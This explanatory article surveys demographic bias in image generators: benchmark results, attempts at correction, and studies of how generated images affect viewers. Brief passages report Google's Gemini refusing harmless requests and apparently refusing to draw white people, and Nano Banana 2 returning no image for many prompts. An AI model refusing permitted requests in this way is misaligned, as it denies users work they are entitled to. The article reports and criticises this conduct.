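A user who asks for an engineer and gets a man can try asking for "a woman engineer". This often works, as it did when Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts. But those captions described pictures the model had trained on, whereas someone trying to overcome a default usually wants a combination that is rare in the training data.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where naming the group failed. The open model Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still drew a man in every image they sampled.

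### One scene, three prompts

IMPLICIT-Bench contains 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing one scene. One prompt is neutral, one adds a stereotypical attribute and one adds its opposite. For example, the neutral prompt "A person sprinting on a track field" becomes "A Black person sprinting" in the stereotype version and "A White person sprinting" in the anti-stereotype version. The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of human-written sentence pairs for testing language models.

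Qwen-Image generated three pictures per prompt. Another AI model then classified each picture as showing the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. For neutral prompts, it classified 52% of the pictures as stereotypical and 5% as the opposite.

The researchers grouped the scenes by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. They did the same for Stable Diffusion 3, using that model's own neutral pictures.

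| Model and number of neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, none | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen-Image, one or two | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen-Image, all three | 97% | 54% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, none | 27% | 27% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, one or two | 77% | 37% | 23% |
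| Stable Diffusion 3, all three | 96% | 38% | 48% |

Where Stable Diffusion 3 had a strong default, asking for the opposite produced the stereotype more often than it produced what the prompt said.

The 97% is weak evidence of how well Qwen-Image follows prompts, because in those scenes it drew the stereotype without being asked. Anti-stereotype requests succeeded more often where the default was strong (54%) than where there was none (39%), probably because the scenes without a default include many attributes that are hard to draw or recognise, so requests for either attribute often fail. The last column is better evidence that the default interferes. It gives the share of pictures where the attribute was visible but wrong, which rises from 3% to 31%.

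Many of the attributes behind the 54% figure are not groups, so it is not the success rate for naming a missing group. One set contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one, and another, classed under race, contrasts impoverished Eritreans with wealthy ones. A separate figure for sets that contrast women with men would be more useful to someone who wants an image of a woman mover.

### How the selection affects these figures

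Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 candidate sets and kept those whose neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype on Qwen-Image. Two AI models scored every picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. The lean of a neutral picture was:

|neutral score − anti-stereotype score| − |neutral score − stereotype score|

If the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotype picture 5 and the anti-stereotype picture 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A set stayed in the benchmark if either scoring model gave it a positive average.

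The 52% therefore describes scenes that the researchers chose for their stereotyped defaults, and doesn't measure how common such defaults are. Some sets also qualified partly by chance. On one scoring model's ratings, 87% of a sample of 300 kept sets leaned towards the stereotype in the original pictures, but only 61% did when Qwen-Image generated new ones. Among 300 rejected sets, 9% leaned that way in the new pictures. Weighting these results by the number of kept and rejected sets suggests that about 29% of all the candidates would lean towards the stereotype. Even the candidates came from lists of known stereotypes, so the figure for everyday prompts could be lower.

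Selection matters much less for the comparison between requests. Where the default had been strongest, stereotype requests succeeded 98% of the time in the new pictures, and anti-stereotype requests 52% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection, had an even wider gap.

Many of the "neutral" scenes also contain a hint. In a language-model check of 300 candidate scenes, only 37% had no cue for either side. In one scene, a person counting a few bills at a grocery counter already seems short of money. Asking for "a rich person" there contradicts the rest of the prompt as well as the image generator's default.

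### Commercial models on the neutral prompts

The researchers also gave the neutral prompts to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

| Model | Average stereotype score (0 to 5) | Pictures that matched the prompt | Requests that returned a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% | 100% |
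| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

GPT Image 2 matched the prompts best and had the most stereotyped defaults, though the scores are close. All four models drew a white couple for a prompt about a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom. Nano Banana 2's score is hard to compare with the others because it returned no picture for 44% of the race prompts. Some of those prompts, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", barely describe a picture, so the model may not have refused all of them out of caution.

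Dai and colleagues did not report how the two commercial models handled anti-stereotype requests. Both might well draw a woman mover when asked, since they followed the neutral prompts much more reliably than the open models did.

### When a named feature disappears

Being a woman is a marked feature among movers. If models inherently tended to over-emphasise such features, as Ferreira claims, "woman" should have strongly affected the picture. Instead, Qwen-Image left that feature out.

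But naming Sudan put tennis players in robes. In both cases, the model drew the more familiar combination, pairing movers with men and Sudan with robes. A named feature may therefore be exaggerated in one scene and ignored in another, depending on whether the name or the scene has the stronger associations. This would also explain why DALL-E, asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, drew her only attending it. This explanation keeps Ferreira's idea of competing links but drops his claim that the marked feature always gains from them. However, the evidence comes from different models, and a proper test would put the same named groups into many scenes on one model.

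Using Stable Diffusion 3, Dai and colleagues compared pictures of a subject in its original scene with pictures from the bare prompt "a photo of" that subject. The two sets often differed in the direction and strength of their lean, by more than chance would explain. An audit that uses only prompts like "a photo of a nurse" may therefore miss a different lean in pictures of a nurse doing something.

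White people are the default in most audits, but in some scenes they can be the marked case, and the user has to add the word "white". For example, the benchmark's stereotype for sprinting on a track or dribbling a basketball on an outdoor court is a Black person, so the anti-stereotype prompt has to include "White".

Such scenes seem to be uncommon. Only 66 of the 516 candidates that CrowS-Pairs classes under race or skin colour passed the selection, the smallest share of any category. A strong white default could explain this, since it would keep stereotypes about Black people from appearing unless the prompt mentions race. The scoring models may also have missed some racial cues. Human raters gave one picture of a resort worker driving a golf cart an average stereotype score of 4.25, while one of the models gave it 0.

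### Correction depends on knowing the stereotype

Users can't correct a default they haven't noticed, so Dai and colleagues tested two automatic methods on Qwen-Image. In the first, a language model rewrote the neutral prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. The second, called steering, changed the prompt's vectors directly. For example, to steer a picture of a mover away from men, the program subtracted the vectors for "a man mover" from those for "a woman mover" and added twice the difference to the neutral prompt's vectors.

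The researchers scored each picture as follows and then averaged the results:

100 × (1 − stereotype score ÷ 5)

A picture that no longer showed the requested scene scored 0, so a method couldn't do well by drawing something else. Qwen-Image averaged 27.4 without any correction. The table shows the change in points when the method received the right stereotype, had to retrieve one from the benchmark's list, or received none.

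| Method | No stereotype | Retrieved stereotype | Right stereotype supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | −0.8 | +2.9 | +8.6 |
| Steering with the attribute words | not tested | +1.8 | +7.9 |
| Steering with the two full prompts | not tested | +0.5 | +9.5 |

When the language model was given the stereotype, its new prompt for the mover said "regardless of gender". Without the stereotype, it described "a professional mover" in work attire, which does not address gender. The retrieval step found the right stereotype for only 40% of the prompts. When the right stereotype was removed from the list, no method improved on the uncorrected model, so the list evidently helps mainly with stereotypes it already contains.

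Even the gain of 9.5 points came with a drop in the share of pictures that matched the prompt, from 87.5% to 67.5%. The gain also depends on which model does the scoring. A third AI model, which had no part in building the benchmark, also rated the pictures as less stereotyped, but its combined scores showed no clear improvement.

FairPro uses a language model to predict the stereotype, and the models it was applied to also produced images far from an even split. Friedrich and colleagues reworded prompts in several languages to reduce gender bias. They found that this was largely ineffective and sometimes made the images match the prompt less well.

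### The words hidden in DALL-E 2's prompts

Developers can also name groups on the user's behalf. In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that the system would draw people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. The change applied to prompts like "firefighter" that described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI reported that users became 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

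OpenAI did not explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some users' prompts. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a similar test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, which produced an image of a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK".

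The words that Offert and Phan list all name groups that the default tended to leave out. They object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", because the model's associations stayed the same. They accept that the hidden words arguably challenge the idea of an unmarked human being, but they think the remedy mainly served OpenAI's commercial interests.

Words that a system secretly adds to a prompt have the same practical weaknesses as words the user types. Suppose a model never draws women as movers, and a system adds "woman" to half the prompts. If the model follows 54% of those additions, only 27% of the pictures will show women. The added word can also change other parts of the picture. DALL-E drew a worn-down house beside an African man, so a hidden "Africa" could make the surroundings look poorer without the user knowing why.

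### Google's Vikings

Google went further with the Gemini app, which gained image generation in early February 2024, but the company paused pictures of people about three weeks later. *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (Gizmodo, 2024) reports that users had complained about Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Elon Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

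Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether Google had added words to prompts, as OpenAI had.

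Raghavan also defended the original aim. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to be of one ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

A rule that varies people's race whenever the prompt leaves it unstated will fail on Vikings, because the word "Viking" already limits who could plausibly appear. "A German soldier in 1943" also sets limits by giving a place and a date, unlike Ferreira's "technology conference". The reported refusals also reverse exnomination. Gemini may have treated "white", which usually goes unsaid, as too sensitive to draw.

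### What the companies do now

Google began restoring pictures of people in August 2024, first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles", but doesn't explain what determines who appears in the new version's pictures. Balestri's audit in January 2026 found little of the old variety in Gemini's pictures. Google may have dropped the tuning, or may apply it only in some products. Nano Banana 2's missing pictures suggest that excessive caution also remains a problem.

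OpenAI moved from hidden keywords to full prompt revision with DALL-E 3, then built image generation into GPT-4o itself, as its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-4o's pictures showed more varied people than DALL-E 3's, though some skew remained. OpenAI also relaxed its rules on what users may request. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that one aim was to avoid unintended value judgements, and that swastikas are no longer completely off limits because they can have educational or cultural uses.

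OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) says the core safety measures have the same basis as those for ChatGPT Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. GPT Image 2's score on the neutral prompts suggests that many stereotyped defaults remain despite whatever OpenAI now does about representation.

### Asking five models for diversity

Users can ask for diversity in general instead of naming a group. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models and five jobs: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. Each model drew ten pictures per job from a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a prompt with added diversity instructions. At least two people labelled each picture, using "Asian", "Black" and "White" for race and leaving rarer labels out of the totals.

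The table gives simple averages of the published percentages across the five jobs.

| Model | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White people, plain prompt | White people, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |

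FLUX.1-dev came closest to a mix. Its average share of women barely changed, but its software engineers went from 70% white to an even three-way split. Three models largely replaced one default with another. Grok-2 drew only men as chief executives from the plain prompt and only women from the diversity prompt. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo stopped drawing white people altogether, but its new pictures weren't varied within most jobs. For example, all its nurses were Black and all its teachers were Asian.

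Adding the word "diversity" to the same model's prompt also didn't bring in every missing group. The plain prompt produced only Black men as athletes, and the diversity prompt produced only Black women. To get a white or Asian athlete, a user would probably have to name the group.

One likely reason for the uniformity is that the models draw each picture separately. A single chief executive can't be diverse, so the instruction may usually produce a woman who isn't white, and repeated requests then produce similar pictures. OpenAI avoided this by adding different hidden keywords to different requests.

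DALL-E 3's plain prompts were probably not a true baseline, because the model rewrites prompts in a way meant to vary the people it draws. Even so, 60% to 100% of the people it drew for each job were Asian. With ten pictures per prompt, small changes such as the fall in the share of women among DALL-E 3's athletes from 90% to 71% could easily be chance. Chance can't plausibly explain Grok-2's switch from no women to all women, but the study is best read as a demonstration that one instruction can have very different effects.

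### Changing the training pictures

Developers can also try to change the model itself. OpenAI had to do this partly because removing sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data had created or amplified demographic biases, as its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains. The company corrected for this, but aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broadest filters, which had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

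*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2023) combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions and other details into about 89,000 prompts and had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture for each. It then used these pictures to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, meaning that it trained the existing models further on a smaller set of examples. One version kept the words for ethnicity and gender in the captions, and the other removed them.

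They tested the models on 340 prompts that named no ethnicity or gender, with ten pictures each.

| Model | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| Tuned, captions name groups | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Tuned, captions name no groups | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, original | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
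| Tuned, captions name groups | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |
| Tuned, captions name no groups | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |

Removing the group words produced more women in both models. This fits the wedding example, where labelled photos of the minority did not change the unlabelled default. A picture captioned "a Black woman doctor" teaches the model what to draw for that phrase, but captioning it "a doctor" can change what the model draws for any doctor. The results for skin tone are less consistent, and the software measured it correctly in only 63.4% of the pictures that people checked, compared with 99.9% for gender.

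The mix of pictures used for tuning also matters. After tuning on a smaller set with equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin tones, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 39% of people with light skin, 26% with medium and 34% with dark. Tuning it only on pictures of people with dark skin reversed the original skew, and 81% of the people it drew had dark skin.

Fine-tuning didn't noticeably harm the pictures. In 64% of comparisons, viewers preferred the tuned model's faces to those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the two models' pictures matched their prompts about equally well. But fine-tuning could make over-emphasis worse. The training prompts had two options for clothing, "work clothes" and "ethnic clothes", and the training pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, the model that drew Mexicans going to work in sombreros. A model tuned on such pictures might show a better mix of people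 but also more people in costume. Esposito and colleagues measured gender and skin tone but not clothing.

### Ferreira's objection to random assignment

Ferreira compares safety measures that randomise people's demographics to "moving the bump in a carpet". He is referring to the stories in which ChatGPT-4o made most pastors non-white and half of them women. He argues that a system that assigns race and gender without any weighting does not represent the real make-up of the group it depicts. Its pictures become less realistic and often less useful, because the value of such a system lies in reproducing the features of what people ask for.

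He adds that developers can't do this for every feature a model gets wrong. DALL-E 3 made judges and pastors look too young, even though ChatGPT correctly describes both groups as mostly middle-aged or older when asked. Assigning race and gender at random would not correct the ages, the sombreros or the run-down houses.

Ferreira also thinks developers should not settle for pictures that merely avoid offence. In his courtroom scenes, both the judges and the defendants were white. This avoids the stereotype of white judges sentencing non-white defendants, but only by leaving non-white people out.

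His objection to random assignment is convincing when the prompt implies a particular population, such as Vikings. It is less convincing for generic prompts, because he also argues that these have no correct mix. If there is no correct mix of people for "a technology conference", a random mix can't be less accurate than a room full of white men. Even his own example is doubtful, because he faults ChatGPT-4o for pastors who don't match those in the United States, although the prompt he prints for the stories doesn't mention a country.

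Random assignment also has the advantage of varying the prompt between requests, which more careful prompting doesn't do. A fair spread over a thousand separate requests needs this variation, because a picture of one pastor can't show a mix. Asking for the whole mix in a single picture is unreliable, as Ferreira found with his group of ten pastors.

The random choice can also be weighted. A system could use labour statistics when the prompt names a country, vary people more freely when it names none, and leave prompts about Vikings unchanged. Prompts like "a pastor" are harder, because the right weights for a user in Nairobi would be wrong for one in Seoul, and the system may not know where the user is.

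## Effects on people who see the images

The case for correcting image generators depends partly on how skewed pictures affect the people who see them. Papers about these systems often predict harm to viewers without measuring it. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) report what they describe as the first randomised trial of exposure to generated faces.

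### How alike the faces are

AlDahoul and colleagues first measured whether Stable Diffusion XL makes people of the same race look too similar, which they call racial homogenisation. They generated 1,000 images for each of six races and used face-recognition software to turn each face into a vector. They then averaged each face's cosine similarity to all the others of the same race. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the least alike.

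These scores depend less on clothing and background than the CLIP scores for the Sudanese tennis players did. But the software may be better at telling white faces apart, and the researchers don't report scores for real faces, which would help check this. They also fine-tuned the model on varied photographs from Flickr, which lowered the average score to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino ones. The model can therefore draw more varied faces, although new poses and lighting may account for part of the drop.

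The paper's abstract also says that the model gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards and traditional dress. This claim seems to rest on a small sample of images that the researchers themselves examined.

### Six pictures and a guess

In each of four experiments, American participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each one, and then guessed a percentage. Some saw stereotyped pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw more varied ones from the researchers' fine-tuned versions. For each percentage, another 135 people guessed without seeing any pictures. The table compares the other groups' guesses with those of the people who saw no pictures.

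| What participants guessed | Stereotyped pictures | Guess | Varied pictures | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White share of chefs, dietitians or journalists | six white people | no clear change | one person of each race | lower |
| Male share of accountants, mathematicians or tailors | six men | higher | three men, three women | lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | all bearded | higher | varied facial hair | lower |
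| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | all covered | higher | half covered | lower |

Seeing varied generated faces reduced people's biases. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports the same effect for media images in general, based on three experiments with 1,800 people. It is unclear how large the effects of the generated faces were, because AlDahoul and colleagues give significance levels and box plots but no average changes. They calculated that they needed 135 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but don't make clear whether that many people saw each set of pictures.

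The questions about beards and head coverings test over-emphasis, while the other two test skewed defaults. Among the stereotyped pictures, only those of white professionals had no clear effect. Perhaps participants already assumed that most chefs and journalists were white, so they learned little from seeing six more white faces. The pictures were also more one-sided than the model's usual output. About 61% of its chefs were white, so six random chefs would all be white only about 5% of the time.

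A lower guess is not necessarily more accurate, though AlDahoul and colleagues treat it as less biased. Someone who sees one white dietitian among six could underestimate the real share of white dietitians. The questions about each picture may also have exaggerated the effects. Participants described each man's facial hair before guessing how many Middle Eastern men have beards, which made the study's purpose fairly obvious.

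The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. This made no significant difference to the guesses.

### Choosing the likely financial manager

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested how people choose between faces. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw sets of three Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers for 1.5 seconds each, and repeated the task. White men made up 85% of the generated managers, whereas men of any race make up 44.3% of American financial managers.

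Participants chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract fractal patterns instead, this share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 (d = 0.46, a small-to-medium effect). Asian women's share of the choices fell from 20.2% to 17.1%, which accounts for more than half of the increase for white men.

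This is better evidence than a single guess, because the researchers measured the same people before and after, used a control group, and replicated the result in a follow-up experiment. But only about 100 people, including the controls, took part in the main version, and they did the second task right after seeing pictures labelled as financial managers. Glickman and Sharot say further research needs to establish how long the effect lasts.

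### Associations that did not grow stronger

A less direct test gave weaker results. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, had 1,881 Americans use a simulated image generator. Most saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, while others saw only objects such as books and phones. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when "men" and "brilliance" share a key than when "women" and "brilliance" do. A score of 0 means no difference in speed.

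| Pictures of occupations | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| At least three of the stereotypical gender | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All four of the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the association between men and brilliance. Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened the association in the first study, but in the second the drop was clear only in comparison with a group that had not used the generator, and in the third there was no drop. Across the three studies, the reversed pictures reduced the association by an average of about 0.04 compared with pictures of objects only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the pictures changed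 what participants said when asked directly whether men are more brilliant.

The researchers suggest that brief exposure can't add much to an association that is already strong. Another difference is that the questions about beards and financial managers concerned what the pictures showed, while a picture of a male physicist doesn't explicitly show brilliance. The experiments therefore support a narrow effect on what people expect to see, and give little reason to think that looking at pictures for a few minutes changes broader attitudes.

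### From beliefs to conduct

Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw more stereotyped search results favoured men more in hiring decisions. Generated pictures might have the same effect, but the study used ordinary online images.

The mix of images on offer can also affect which ones people choose, and choosing images is part of the job for designers and advertisers. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults, who were more likely to choose stereotyped images when more of the images on offer were stereotyped. Chance explains part of this effect, since someone who picks at random from pictures of five men and one woman will pick a man five times in six on average.

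Participants who knew about the stereotypes could correct for those they considered harmful, but kept choosing those they considered harmless. Many people would probably consider sombreros and saris harmless, so warnings may do little about that kind of over-emphasis.

There is little evidence from everyday life. Sim and colleagues found that frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, but this may be because people with such views use the systems more. Viewers also see stereotypes elsewhere. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images, in which women appeared younger than men across occupations. A field study would need to separate the effect of generated pictures from that of everything else people see.

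### From what people expect to what they approve of

In their study of religious images, Mark Alfano, Ferreira and colleagues argue that generated pictures could gradually change what people consider normal. The philosopher Rae Langton has argued that pornography can shape ideas about sex even though nobody treats it as an official authority. A kind of representation gains authority the more often people see it and the less often anyone contests it. Image generators could gain authority this way because they supply any number of pictures faster than people can find real ones.

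The social theorist Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes descriptive expectations, about what people will see, from normative expectations, about how things ought to be. When the two conflict and nobody challenges what people see, she argues, the normative expectations slowly shift to match. Applied to generated images, the argument runs as follows:

1. People see generated images often.
2. They come to expect the world to look like the images.
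3. They gradually come to think that it ought to look that way.
4. They treat people who differ as exceptions, and institutions do the same.

In Western countries, Christians get their main festivals off work, while members of other religions often have to use their own leave for theirs. Image generators could help to preserve this arrangement, which long predates them, by making Christianity look like the normal religion. Because they also over-emphasise the marked features of other religions, people may judge a Buddhist or Hindu against a caricature of that person's religion.

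People probably see many generated images, as Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion circulate online. Their experiment and one by AlDahoul and colleagues support the idea that seeing such images leads people to expect the world to match them, at least for a few minutes. Neither experiment tested whether people come to approve of what they expect, or whether that approval changes how they treat others.

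In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked participants how image generators should depict men and women at work. Women who had seen only pictures of objects mostly wanted images to match the real workforce, while women who had seen pictures with the genders balanced or reversed mostly wanted equal numbers. Men mostly preferred accuracy whatever they had seen. This suggests that pictures can change some people's views of what image generators should show, but participants weren't asked who should hold the jobs. The study also included no stereotyped pictures, so it can't show whether those shift opinion the other way.

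### When generated images become training data

Generated pictures could also affect later models. Users post them online, and developers collect them with other images to train new models. If each model amplifies a skew in its training data, the skew could grow from one model to the next.

How far it grows depends on how many real photographs remain. Suppose men are 75% of the engineers in real photographs, and each model adds 5 percentage points to whatever its training data shows. If generated pictures always make up the same fraction of the training data, the output settles at:

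share in real photographs + points added ÷ (1 − fraction generated)

| Generated share of training images | Eventual share of men drawn |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 75% | 95% |

The loop therefore adds little until generated pictures make up a large part of the data, and this kind of loop doesn't start if the model doesn't amplify bias. The assumed 5 points is slightly more than the amplification that remained in Seshadri and colleagues' study after they matched captions to prompts.

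Captions could create a second feedback loop even if no model exaggerates. In the earlier wedding example, 40% of a minority's real weddings featured traditional dress, but selective captions led the model to draw it 72% of the time. If the next model learned only from those pictures, with equally selective captions, it would draw traditional dress 91% of the time, and the one after that 97%. Adding real photographs to the training data would slow this down too, and so would captioning every wedding in the same detail.

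Users could add to either loop, since they post the pictures they like. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) found both patterns named in its title in AI images that users had shared in a public Facebook group.

Glickman and Sharot tested a different feedback loop. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and answered "more sad" 53% of the time when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's classifications went from answering "more sad" 50% of the time to 61% over the session. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

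Glickman and Sharot's experiment shows that a machine can enlarge a small human bias and pass it back to people, but their network was a classifier that had to give one answer for each group of faces. When they also trained it on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. An image generator can instead draw 53 sad faces and 47 happy ones, though guidance might push it towards the majority, depending on the settings.

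Other evidence about successive models is mixed. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of men in the pictures rose and then fell across four versions of Stable Diffusion, but the audit didn't measure how much generated material each version was trained on. Esposito and colleagues trained models on generated pictures, and the models' output moved towards the mix they had chosen, so generated training data can reduce a skew as well as increase it.

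AlDahoul and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from the data used to train Stable Diffusion. Men made up half of the faces in the data but 65% of those in the output, while the share of white people fell from 63% to 47%. If both shifts repeated with each generation of models, later models would draw more men and fewer white people. However, the researchers selected the training images by captions containing words such as "woman" and "man", whereas the prompt was "a person", and this mismatch may explain some of the gender shift.

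For a direct test, researchers would retrain one generator several times, each time replacing a known share of its real training images with its own output. To cover over-emphasis, they would have to count how often traditional dress and run-down houses appear, as well as men and women.

### Why the same exaggeration can do unequal harm

Even when a model exaggerates a feature equally for two groups, the harm can differ, partly because viewers know more about some groups than others. Suppose a viewer remembers 200 people from one group and ten from another, and half of each group have the feature. The viewer then sees 20 generated pictures of each group, all showing the feature. If the viewer weights every example equally, their estimate of how common the feature is rises from 50% to 55% for the familiar group (120 of 220) and to 83% for the unfamiliar one (25 of 30). Most American viewers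 have seen far more Americans than Sudanese people, so equally exaggerated pictures could mislead them more about Sudanese people.

The emphasised feature may also imply something worse about one group than about another. A run-down hut suggests that a country is poor, whereas a chalet suggests a holiday. This may be why Kiden and colleagues' Ugandan raters found the images of their own group demeaning far more often than the Swiss raters did.

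Other generated pictures can lead viewers to associate a feature with something bad. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a terrorist", the people it drew were most often Middle Eastern and never white. A viewer who often sees such pictures alongside pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men may come to connect these men's beards, but not white men's, with terrorism, even though a beard is not evidence of it.

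Harm also depends on what viewers can do to the people depicted. An exaggerated idea of how snowy Finland is might lead a tourist to pack the wrong clothes, while an exaggerated link between a group and crime could affect how police officers or employers treat its members. These are predictions, since none of the experiments measured how participants treated members of the groups they had seen.

Less evidence exists on how the images affect members of the depicted groups. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow portrayals could lower people's self-esteem, or worsen their performance by reminding them of negative stereotypes, but they tested neither. In Sim and colleagues' second study, women who saw images that reversed stereotypes associated brilliance with men less strongly (0.06) than women who saw only objects (0.17), while men's scores hardly changed. The difference between women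 and men was not statistically clear, and the third study does not report women's scores separately.

A disabled user who asks for a picture of a disabled person leading a meeting and gets one of someone else in charge has been let down, even if nobody else sees the image. Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers who made that request to DALL-E, told Science News Explores, in *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, "I identify as disabled. Lots of folks do."
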